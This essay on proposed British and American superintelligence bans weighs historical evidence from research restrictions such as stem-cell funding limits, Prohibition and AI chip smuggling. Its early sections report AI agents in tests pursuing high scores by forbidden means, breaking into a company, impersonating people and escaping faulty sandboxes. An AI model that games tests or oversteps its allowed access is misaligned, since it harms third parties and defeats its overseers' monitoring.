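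*Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), published on the right-wing American website RedState, treats the similarity of the two bills as suspicious and repeats a claim that ControlAI drafted the American bill in London. But the line it cites from *Time* magazine says that ControlAI wrote the British bill and "consulted on" the American one. Advising on a bill is ordinary lobbying, though it shows that the same campaigners had a proposal ready in both countries before the public had heard of an escape.

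In September, Jacob Coxon, an engineer leaving Anthropic, warned that people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, called the public outcry "a prime opportunity" to work towards an international prohibition. Critics of virus research had used the laboratory mistakes of 2014 in much the same way.

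The incidents probably helped bring the idea of a ban to Parliament and Congress, though they probably did not produce the idea. They also brought it new supporters. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

### Is the alarm inflated?

Techdirt objects to the word "rogue", which many journalists and politicians used for the agents, arguing that it makes software sound like a person with bad intentions and hides what happened. The criticism has some merit, because readers who hear that AI has "gone rogue" may imagine a rebellion, whereas METR found agents trying to do well in a test by forbidden means. The Anthropic and Meta cases began with mistakes by the people who set up the tests. People who see the problem as a disobedient machine, rather than a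 faulty sandbox, will want a ban on building such machines instead of better sandboxes.

RedState goes much further and calls the whole alarm "AI Doomerism", a fear it says politicians are using to bring the industry under government control. It also asks who would enforce a worldwide ban, which is a fair question but doesn't affect whether the agents were dangerous.

The argument about language also has limits. An agent that breaks into a company to score well in a test does the same damage as one that hates the company, and it may be harder to predict. Techdirt itself describes the agents' impersonation of people as worrying. A better reason to doubt the bills is that they go far beyond the problems investigators found, which were failures of isolation, monitoring and disclosure. The government could require companies to fix all of these without banning any research.

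Defenders of the bills can answer that safer tests would only address current systems. If developers cannot reliably contain today's agents, they may have no chance of containing far more capable ones, and by then it would be too late to learn from mistakes. Miotti thinks slowing down would not reduce the risk of extinction, because it would only delay superintelligence. He wants AI development other than superintelligence to continue, including for defence. But the incidents alone are too weak as evidence to persuade a confident sceptic to support life sentences.

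### Have governments done too little?

Many people thought governments had done far too little. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, the investor Greg Jensen of Bridgewater Associates predicted that they would not act until AI started killing people. He compared the situation to February 2020, shortly before COVID-19 spread across the world. Miotti wrote in *Time* that governments should not wait for "another warning shot". Sobel used the same phrase, warning that "we may not get many more", and wants ministers to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security.

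The official record gives this view considerable support. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents and a real victim, yet the White House and the companies responded mainly with promises they could break without legal penalty. The wiki incident is the clearest sign of a gap, because if OpenAI knew for months and kept quiet, other companies lost the chance to check their own systems. American nuclear regulators addressed a similar weakness after Three Mile Island by making reporting compulsory.

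According to Common Dreams, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wants a law requiring every AI researcher to post information about training runs in a public database, so that academics, auditors and rival companies can warn of problems. This could reveal secrets and help competitors, but it would let research continue and address what went wrong more directly than a ban would.

Some proposals may have been excessive even though the measures governments adopted were too weak. Campaigners asked for a ban on a technology that does not exist, while governments had not yet required the basic precautions that would have caught several of the actual failures.

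### No research ban by December 2026

By the start of December 2026, no AI incident had led to a ban on AI research in Britain or the United States, and both governments opposed one.

In Britain, Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning a backbencher proposed it rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much past its second reading, the first full debate. The government did not rule out all new laws, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was considering narrower measures against threats to national security. A month later, the government still could not agree on how far the rules should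 go, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

The American bill had poor prospects in a Republican Congress, but in November the Democrats won both chambers. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original House sponsors, immediately called for the party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda from the first day. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The sponsors will have to introduce their bill again, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January. Even if every Democrat voted for it, the party would be 11 senators short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

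Voters seem to care about AI. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined two issues, so someone worried about electricity prices could give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. Local votes suggest that practical complaints mattered. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters passed about 33 of some 45 local measures to restrict data centres, mainly because of utility bills, noise and the strain on infrastructure.

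These local measures can legally block construction of some sites where AI research happens. They are probably the closest thing to a binding halt on AI that Americans adopted in 2026, and their supporters' main complaints were unrelated to any AI accident.

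## How much research a ban stops

The evidence on how much AI research a ban would stop comes from other fields, because neither Britain nor the United States has tried one. In biology and medicine, scientists have halted experiments by agreement, and governments have restricted research by withholding funding, controlling drugs and threatening prison.

### Why most people stop before anyone is caught

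A large company would probably obey a research ban on the day it took effect. Its lawyers would warn the directors that they could go to prison. Banks, insurers and the firms that rent out computers would worry about their own liability. Engineers with families and mortgages would refuse to do the work even if a manager asked. All of this could happen before any inspections took place.

Universities would refuse to submit grant applications for illegal projects, and journal editors would reject papers about them. A scientist who cannot publish has little to show a future employer, so students would choose other subjects for their doctorates. The resulting shortage of researchers would take years to develop, but it would outlast the law, because a field that has trained nobody for a decade has few people to restart it.

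When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI, which the authorities could easily identify and fine, closed its service to Italians, while some of its anonymous users looked for ways round the block. A research ban would probably also work best on organisations that are easy to find and penalise.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

Criminologists distinguish between the certainty of punishment (how likely an offender is to be punished) and its severity. Durlauf and Nagin find overwhelming evidence that the threat of punishment can deter crime, but little evidence that harsher punishments deter much more. Drawing on a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, concludes in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) that the chance of being caught deters people far more than even very harsh penalties, partly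 because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

In *Deterrence*, a later chapter, Nagin describes five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In a randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay if they faced an imminent threat of even a short time in jail. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of a similar group. In Richmond, Virginia, longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no visible effect. The last two studies found no clear drop in crime when young people reached the age at which they faced adult courts and harsher sentences.

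Nagin concludes that most of the deterrent effect of a possible sentence comes from its first months, and that adding years to an already long sentence deters little. Much of what people fear comes with the arrest itself, when they may lose their job, their reputation and their friends' respect.

A shorter sentence can mean more prison time on average if offenders are more likely to be caught. Someone who faces a 20-year sentence but has a 1 per cent chance of being caught can expect, on average, about ten weeks in prison, compared with six months for someone who faces one year but has a 50 per cent chance of being caught.

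The life sentences in the British superintelligence bill may therefore deter few people who would not be deterred by a five-year sentence. The bill's register of computing suppliers could matter more if it made illegal projects easier to find.

None of these studies was about scientists. AI researchers are well paid and depend on their reputations, so they would probably lose more from an arrest than most people in Nagin's studies. But a researcher who believes AI will cure diseases, or that a rival state is about to build it first, may accept a risk of arrest that would deter a thief.

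### The moratorium before Asilomar

In July 1974, a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee could not punish anyone who refused. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions.

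No one is known to have broken the moratorium. Only a few laboratories had the skills to do the work, and most of the scientists involved knew one another. They also depended on each other for materials. Stanley Cohen, who supplied many of them with the ring of bacterial DNA they needed for cloning, asked them to agree not to use it for the most worrying experiments. Everyone knew that a meeting would soon reconsider the question, so obeying would delay their work by only some months.

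There is no meaningful way to compare the amount of research before and after the moratorium, because biologists had first cloned DNA in bacteria only in 1973. The moratorium delayed certain recombinant DNA experiments by about seven months and did not restrict others. The field then grew very fast, and by the end of 1982 a company was selling human insulin made by bacteria.

Some scientists relocated or evaded the rules later, when the rules were compulsory and money was at stake. In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for the scientists it funded, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tom Maniatis left Harvard for the California Institute of Technology, where he could continue cloning genes. In 1977, researchers at a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the rat insulin gene used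 a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material.

The NIH required extreme precautions for cloning human genes, so in 1978 Walter Gilbert's group from Harvard went to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, to try to clone the gene for human insulin. They failed because rat DNA had contaminated their samples. Scientists working with the new company Genentech made human insulin first, that same year, using a gene they had built from chemicals, which the strictest rules did not cover. The guidelines led one group to work abroad and gave its rivals a reason to use another method, but both groups worked openly, and neither change made the work obviously more dangerous.

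### American limits on stem-cell money

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for research on human embryonic stem cells only if scientists used cell lines that already existed. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists obtained them by destroying embryos a few days old. Scientists could still legally use other money to study new lines. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin, who first isolated the cells in 1998, had relied on a company for funding. President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009.

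*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates the effect by starting with 16 important papers that the NIH had listed before the announcement. It counts how many later papers by American and by foreign scientists cited these 16 each year. It does the same for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that also began to attract much more research in 1998 and that the policy did not cover. The gap between American and foreign work on RNA interference shows roughly what the gap in stem-cell research would have been without the policy.

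By this measure, American stem-cell research ran 35 to 40 per cent below its expected level after 2001. The shortfall was about 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 but only 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. It was largest in 2003, at about 60 per cent. By 2007, Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a shortfall.

Scientists at the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere did not. Research that Americans did with foreign partners also declined less than research by Americans alone. Furman and colleagues think that the leading universities found private money and that other researchers worked with people in countries with looser rules. Many states later paid for stem-cell research, but little of this money had arrived when the recovery began.

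Furman and colleagues estimate that output had already fallen by 51 per cent in 2001, although Bush announced the policy only that August and papers usually appear six months to a year after the work starts. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put applications for stem-cell money on hold. That is plausible and, if correct, means that research can shrink before any rule exists. But the early fall could also mean that something besides the policy was holding Americans back.

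Running a second laboratory took money and patience. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego said he was limiting his work in the field. He needed private donations to pay for separate staff, equipment and supplies.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found that Americans had worked on 34 per cent of them, about the same as their share of papers on RNA interference (34 per cent) and other stem cells (29 per cent).

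The two findings can both be true. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so the bad early years hardly affect the total for the decade. The policy seems to have caused a sharp dip that lasted about three years, followed by a recovery.

Vakili and colleagues also show that the work shifted towards states that funded it and collaborators in permissive countries. Output kept rising in states that began funding the research in 2005 or 2006, such as California and Massachusetts, and fell in states that never did. Almost 30 per cent of the American papers had foreign coauthors, and Americans worked with scientists in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with scientists in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in other fields. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article, argued that the policy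 had increased funding worldwide by provoking states, companies and charities to step in.

The same study contains a better test of an outright ban. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, as restrictive, in most cases because their laws banned research on human embryonic stem cells. Scientists in these countries contributed to 28 per cent of papers on other stem cells but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic stem cells. If the two shares would otherwise have been equal, the restrictions cut research there by about 60 per cent.

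That figure is rough. Some of these countries changed their rules during the decade, and public disapproval may have discouraged scientists as much as the law did. Germany also allowed its scientists to import older cell lines, so some of the remaining work was legal. But the contrast with the United States is large, because scientists there found other funding within a few years of the government withdrawing its own. Restrictions that applied regardless of who paid seem to have kept output down for the whole decade.

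### Psychedelic drugs after 1970

Psychiatrists in the 1950s and early 1960s tested LSD and similar drugs as treatments for alcoholism, anxiety and other conditions. Lester Grinspoon and James Bakalar counted more than 1,000 clinical papers published between 1950 and the mid-1960s, covering about 40,000 patients. By the late 1970s, American studies in which people took these drugs had almost disappeared, and they remained rare until 1990.

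The Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which usually gets the blame, restricted research without forbidding it. The act put LSD, psilocybin and similar drugs in Schedule I, its strictest category, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Scientists could still apply for permission to study them, but they had to satisfy several agencies, store the drugs under tight security and find funding for work on a substance the government had declared medically useless. A 1971 United Nations treaty spread similar controls to other countries.

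LSD research was already shrinking when Congress restricted the drug. A 1962 law required drug companies to show in well-controlled trials that their products worked, which was difficult with LSD because patients could tell it from a placebo. Sandoz, its Swiss manufacturer, stopped supplying it to most researchers in 1965 and 1966 as recreational use spread. A group in Maryland kept treating patients until the mid-1970s. As with American nuclear power, the restriction probably prolonged the decline more than it caused it.

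Little of the research moved abroad, because most other countries had adopted the same controls. Switzerland let a few psychiatrists use LSD and MDMA with patients between 1988 and 1993, but the programme was tiny compared with what had existed before.

Some therapists carried on illegally. Leo Zeff, a psychologist in California, treated patients in secret for years and taught his methods to others. But therapists like him could not run large controlled trials or publish their patients' results, so they could not establish whether a treatment worked, and other doctors learned little from them. The chemist Alexander Shulgin had more success, because he needed little beyond a small laboratory behind his house. He invented new drugs, tested them on himself and a circle of friends, and described 179 compounds in a book he published with his wife in 1991.

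The revival also took place without a change in the law. Rick Strassman began giving the drug DMT to volunteers at the University of New Mexico in 1990, with the authorities' permission. A psilocybin study at Johns Hopkins University in 2006 attracted more scientists and private donors, and dozens of trials followed. The drugs stayed in Schedule I throughout, but officials became more willing to approve studies and donors became more willing to pay for them.

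### Edited embryos and He Jiankui

Scientists began editing the genes of human embryos after the invention of CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for changing DNA. In April 2015, a team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first such experiment, on embryos that could not have developed into babies. The team's leader, Junjiu Huang, said that *Nature* and *Science* had rejected the paper, partly on ethical grounds. A less prestigious journal accepted it within two days, so the rejections hardly delayed publication.

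Most restrictions distinguish between studying an edited embryo in a dish and starting a pregnancy with one. Britain licensed laboratory research in 2016. The US federal government does not fund it but allows private funding, and a team in Oregon published a major experiment in 2017. Since the end of 2015, however, Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on such pregnancies prohibited them, a few of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed them.

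He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and tried to disable a gene called CCR5 in their embryos so that the children would resist infection. The editing was medically unnecessary, because doctors can already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm. He had gone on unpaid leave early in 2018. Chinese investigators later found that he had used a forged ethical review. In his application, he compared the project to in vitro fertilisation, which had won a Nobel prize.

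He Jiankui had told several scientists in the United States about his secret project, including a Nobel laureate. Some of them objected, but nobody alerted the public. The journalist Antonio Regalado found traces of the project and revealed it in November 2018, after twin girls had been born. Three days after that report, He Jiankui described the experiment at a conference in Hong Kong. His data suggested that the editing had not copied the protective mutation found in nature and might have affected only some of the girls' cells. A third gene-edited child was born in 2019.

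In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. When he began his work, Chinese rules forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but set no specific criminal penalty. China made doing so a crime in 2021, with a sentence of up to seven years.

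This ban has held better than those in the other cases. Many laboratories can use CRISPR and many fertility clinics can transfer embryos, but only one team is known to have combined the two to produce children. However, the practice wasn't established when it was banned, so the ban only had to keep people from starting, which is probably easier than making them stop. There may also be cases we don't know about. We know about He Jiankui because he wanted to be famous, but a doctor who secretly edited embryos for a rich client would have no reason to announce it.

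Some work has moved abroad. In 2016, the New York doctor John Zhang helped a couple have a baby with DNA from a third person. He transferred the embryo in Mexico because the American restrictions would have prevented him from doing so at home. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, an American company that wants to correct genetic diseases in embryos, had considered working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it was doing only laboratory research and would not attempt a pregnancy until it had shown that the method was safe.

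### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

None of these four restrictions blocked an industry as valuable as AI. Several were easier to obey because few people stood to make much money by disobeying. The research group AI Impacts has therefore looked for cases in which the incentive was large. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers situations in which someone could expect to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others, rather than fear of losing their own money.

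Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these estimates of what people gave up:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held people back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the climate | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
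| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and local opposition |
| Challenge trials, which infect volunteers to test vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards that get blamed for harm but not for delay |

The geoengineering case bears most directly on research, because research was held back without a general law. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo for about three decades. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years after a prominent scientist broke the taboo in 2006. Disapproval alone had apparently suppressed most of the research, but it quickly stopped working when someone with enough prestige defied it.

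The most serious objection, which AI Impacts raises itself, is that it is unclear who could have collected the value. If a country cooled the planet, everyone would benefit, so no company gave up trillions of dollars by leaving the idea alone. Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by finishing their vaccines two months earlier. AI companies, by contrast, can charge their customers directly, and their investors are betting enormous sums that they will. The fact that people passed up chances to make the world richer therefore does not necessarily show that they would give up a technology that could make them rich.

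The choice of cases also favours restraint, because the researchers looked for examples of it, partly by brainstorming. Their list therefore can't be used to estimate how often people resist a technology. AI Impacts names many more candidates, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction, but has not investigated them, and some may simply have been bad ideas. The list could also be biased in the other direction, since a technology that nobody built leaves few records.

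Nuclear power is a particularly doubtful precedent for stopping AI. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky claim that the United States essentially destroyed its nuclear industry through regulation, and infer that people are quite capable of stopping AI. But American reactor orders had collapsed, largely for economic reasons, before the rules that followed Three Mile Island. The precedent would be closer if utilities had been desperate to build reactors when those rules arrived.

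AI Impacts also notes differences that make AI harder to restrain. Thousands of people have already built careers in AI, whereas geoengineering was a small subject when scientists shunned it. Officials can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that trains AI from one that updates a search engine. If a single powerful system could cause a global disaster, a rule that most people obey might not be enough to prevent one.

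### Two guesses about AI

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who led the work on the 2025 draft treaty, estimates that an international agreement banning AI research would reduce total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. He reasons that researchers would fear prison and social stigma, and that investors would leave. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends heavily on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

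Yudkowsky and Soares give a higher estimate. In *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that a law against publishing improved AI algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and almost every company. They accept that some people might share results through an underground network, and would leave the remaining 0.1 per cent to the police and intelligence agencies.

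Neither figure is a measurement. Scher gives no calculation, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite no data. All three support a halt, so they have reason to hope it would work.

The two figures also describe different things. Scher estimates how much research would continue, while Yudkowsky and Soares estimate how many people would refuse to publish illegal algorithms. A scientist can obey a ban on publication and keep experimenting at home. Someone who breaks the ban may contribute far more or far less than the average researcher.

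Scher thinks it is reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. If there were 30,000, then 0.1 per cent of them would be 30 people, perhaps enough for one small laboratory. Between 1 and 10 per cent of their combined effort would equal 300 to 3,000 people working full time, enough for several serious companies.

Earlier cases give some support to the claim that a ban would greatly reduce research, but not to a precise figure. Legal restrictions on embryonic stem-cell research seem to have cut it by about 60 per cent in the countries that had them, well short of Scher's 90 to 99 per cent. But those laws had exceptions, and scientists could look for partners in permissive countries. Clinical research on psychedelics shrank by far more, under controls that covered most of the world and made every study hard to fund. An AI ban in one country would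 probably resemble the stem-cell case, with researchers leaving or forming foreign partnerships. A worldwide ban that also cut off funding and computers could come closer to Scher's range.

Scher's estimate may also become outdated, because companies are training AI systems to do AI research. He thinks such systems could be doing a substantial share of the work, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. The threat of prison works only on people, so a ban could deter nearly every human researcher and still leave a good deal of research going on, if somebody had enough chips to run the systems.

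### How far a reduction in effort slows progress

Cutting research effort by 90 per cent may cut progress by less than that. When thousands of people work on the same problems, many repeat one another's experiments or pursue minor improvements. If most of them stop, the rest can concentrate on the best ideas, so each remaining researcher may achieve more.

Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of effort. If a tenth of the effort continues under a ban, progress runs at √0.1, or about 32 per cent, of its former speed. Progress that would have taken ten years then takes about 32. If speed is directly proportional to effort, the same progress takes 100 years.

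| Effort that continues | Speed under the square-root rule | Time for ten years' progress under the square-root rule | Time if progress is proportional to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 32 years | 100 years |
| 1% | 10% | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.1% | 3% | about 320 years | 10,000 years |

Nobody knows which rule is closer to the truth for AI. The longest times in the table are not forecasts, because they hold only if effort stays at the same low level for centuries and no other science makes the work easier. Real bans stop less research over time because people find ways round them, as American stem-cell researchers did within a few years.

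How much research a ban stops also depends on who continues. The stem-cell researchers who recovered fastest were at the leading universities, so the remaining tenth of an AI workforce could include more than a tenth of its talent. But people in hiding can't easily hire colleagues, ask outsiders for advice or rent large computers, so they could be much slower than the same number of people in an open laboratory.

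A government that wants a long halt has much more reason to pay for strict enforcement than one that wants a short pause. Suppose that a ban lasts five years and research then returns at once to its old level. Under the square-root rule, if a tenth of the effort continued, researchers would make about 1.6 years' progress during the ban, so it would delay AI by about 3.4 years. If only a hundredth continued, they would make half a year's progress, and the delay would be 4.5 years. Cutting illegal research by another nine-tenths would therefore add only about a year to the delay. Over a 30-year ban, the same cut would add about six and a half years.

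## Where prohibited activity went under earlier bans

When a government bans something, people who want to continue can move to a country where it is still legal, carry on illegally in private, or work in a secret programme run by a state. These routes, which critics of AI bans often mention together, suit different people and leave different traces. Someone who emigrates can usually work in the open. He Jiankui, who worked illegally, had to hide his embryo editing from the authorities and kept the project small. A secret state programme has police protection, so it can employ thousands of people for years.

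Hidden activity is hard to count, so the figures below for how much continued under a ban are all estimates, and some could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Alcohol in the United States

From January 1920 to December 1933, American law forbade people to make, sell, transport or import alcoholic drinks. Buying and drinking them stayed legal. The law also had large gaps, since doctors could prescribe whiskey, churches and synagogues could obtain wine, and families could ferment fruit juice at home. Illegal stills and breweries supplied much of the remaining alcohol. Some also came from distillers in Canada and Britain, who sold to smugglers without breaking their own countries' laws. The federal government began with about 1,500 agents to police more than 100 million people.

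Nobody recorded illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated how much people drank from statistics on the deaths, mental illness and crime that drinking causes. They estimated that consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level when the ban began, then rose to between 60 and 70 per cent over the next several years. Consumption just after repeal was almost the same as in the last years of the ban. The law may therefore have been doing little to reduce drinking by 1933, although the Depression had also left people with less money to spend on alcohol.

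These indirect measures have faults. Cirrhosis, a liver disease common among heavy drinkers, often takes years to kill. Because the liver can partly recover when someone stops drinking, cirrhosis deaths reflect a fall in drinking much sooner than a rise. Arrests for drunkenness depend on how strictly the police enforce the law. Poisonous liquor could also have raised the number of deaths blamed on alcohol without any increase in drinking.

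Miron later became more sceptical that Prohibition had worked, concluding in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999) that it had only a modest effect on consumption and might have increased it. He suggested this might be because drinkers were willing to pay more, the ban made alcohol more attractive, or illegal sellers avoided so many taxes and regulations that prices hardly rose. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (2003), Dills and Miron compared death rates across states and estimated that the national ban reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 per cent, and that state bans had done very little.

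These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 30 per cent figure compares drinking under the ban with drinking before it, while the estimates in the later papers are meant to separate the ban's effect from everything else that changed. Cirrhosis was already declining before 1920, so part of the early fall in drinking might have happened without the ban.

Smuggling also changed what people drank. Beer is harder to hide than whiskey because it takes up more space for the same amount of alcohol. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that considers Prohibition a failure, reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent and the price of spirits by 270 per cent. It argues that Americans ended up drinking more spirits than they had before the ban.

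Some of the illegal alcohol was poisonous. Factories still needed alcohol for paint, fuel and solvents, and federal rules required manufacturers to add substances such as methanol so that nobody would drink it. Bootleggers stole this alcohol and tried to purify it, often badly. In 1927 the government required more methanol, though officials knew people were drinking the alcohol. The journalist Deborah Blum has cited estimates of at least 10,000 deaths by the end of Prohibition, but there was no reliable national count.

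The worst single case involved Jamaica ginger, a patent medicine with a high alcohol content. The government required it to contain enough bitter ginger to put drinkers off, and inspectors checked by boiling off the liquid and weighing what was left. In 1930 two men in Boston replaced some of the ginger with an industrial chemical, which they chose because it would pass this test. They seem to have thought it harmless, but it damaged drinkers' nerves and left tens of thousands of them partly paralysed.

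Concealment only partly caused these injuries. The government had ordered manufacturers to add the methanol, when it could have chosen an additive that tasted disgusting but wasn't lethal. But because the trade was hidden, drinkers had no trustworthy labels or honest brewers to rely on, and sellers who poisoned their customers were hard to trace.

### Bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the owner of the winning machine receives new bitcoin. Mining takes warehouses of specialised machines and a lot of electricity, so it should be easy to find. In May and June 2021, Chinese authorities began ordering miners to shut down, and in September the central government extended the crackdown to the whole country.

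China's share of the world's bitcoin mining power fell from about three-quarters in September 2019 to about 44 per cent in May 2021, according to researchers at the University of Cambridge. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that in their data the share dropped to zero in July, was still close to zero in August, and jumped to 22.3 per cent in September, second only to the United States.

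The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes this return to covert mining. By January 2022 China had 21.11 per cent of the network's computing power, a little under half its share before the ban. The network had by then grown back to about its earlier size, so Chinese miners were probably running about half as much computing power as in May 2021.

That estimate depends on miners' internet addresses. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and divide the winnings. Some pools tell the Cambridge researchers where their members' computers appear to be. A miner in Sichuan can disguise their location with a VPN, as Italians did to reach ChatGPT, or with a similar relay called a proxy. The researchers have warned that their figures for Germany and Ireland are probably too high for this reason. Pools that don't share this data may also have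 a different mix of members.

The jump between August and September is therefore suspicious, because miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining industry in a month. The South China Morning Post reports that many had apparently hidden behind foreign proxies until they felt safe enough to stop using them. If so, the actual Chinese share never reached zero. It could also have been higher than 21 per cent in January, because some miners may still have been hiding.

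Another measurement shows that the ban did have a large effect at first. The bitcoin network's total computing power, estimated from how quickly it solves puzzles, fell by about half between May and early July 2021. Proxies can hide where machines are, but they don't affect this estimate, so most Chinese miners must have stopped, at least briefly.

Many mining machines left China. By January 2022 the United States had 37.84 per cent of the world's mining power, and Kazakhstan had also gained a large share. Kazakhstan's power stations could not meet the extra demand, and the authorities cut miners off that winter. Miners who stayed in China used small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the main grid, such as local hydropower.

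Secret bitcoin mining in China seems to have done little additional harm, except that officials lost an accurate picture of where the electricity was going. The machines did the same calculations in a hidden shed as in a registered warehouse. The work was also easy to divide, because miners need to exchange very little data with one another.

### AI chips smuggled into China

In October 2022 the United States banned unlicensed exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later and added Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. Smuggling the chips is a crime under American law, but people in China can legally sell them once they arrive. Smugglers therefore have to deceive American officials and manufacturers, while their customers can operate openly.

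*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Researchers use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit for comparing the computing power of different chips. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

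Epoch AI calculated this total in two ways. It started with chips that had allegedly left legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a central estimate of about 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about what reporters and investigators missed. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of the smuggling had been detected.

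Earlier estimates were lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024. It estimated that they could have provided between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power for training AI that China acquired that year, with a central estimate of 10 per cent. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total for 2024 and 2025 at the equivalent of 452,000 H100s. These two estimates and Epoch AI's rely on some of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

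The known cases range from a student who carried six chips to schemes worth billions of dollars. American prosecutors have charged several employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 and suggests that the total was much larger. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia had located only about 86,000. The allegations in both cases were unproven when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

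These two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Many small traders also took part. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found at least 70 sellers in 2024, and one described an order for 2,000 chips. But a few companies with legitimate access to Nvidia's products could apparently move far more than all the couriers with chips in their luggage combined, so one successful prosecution could cut the flow considerably.

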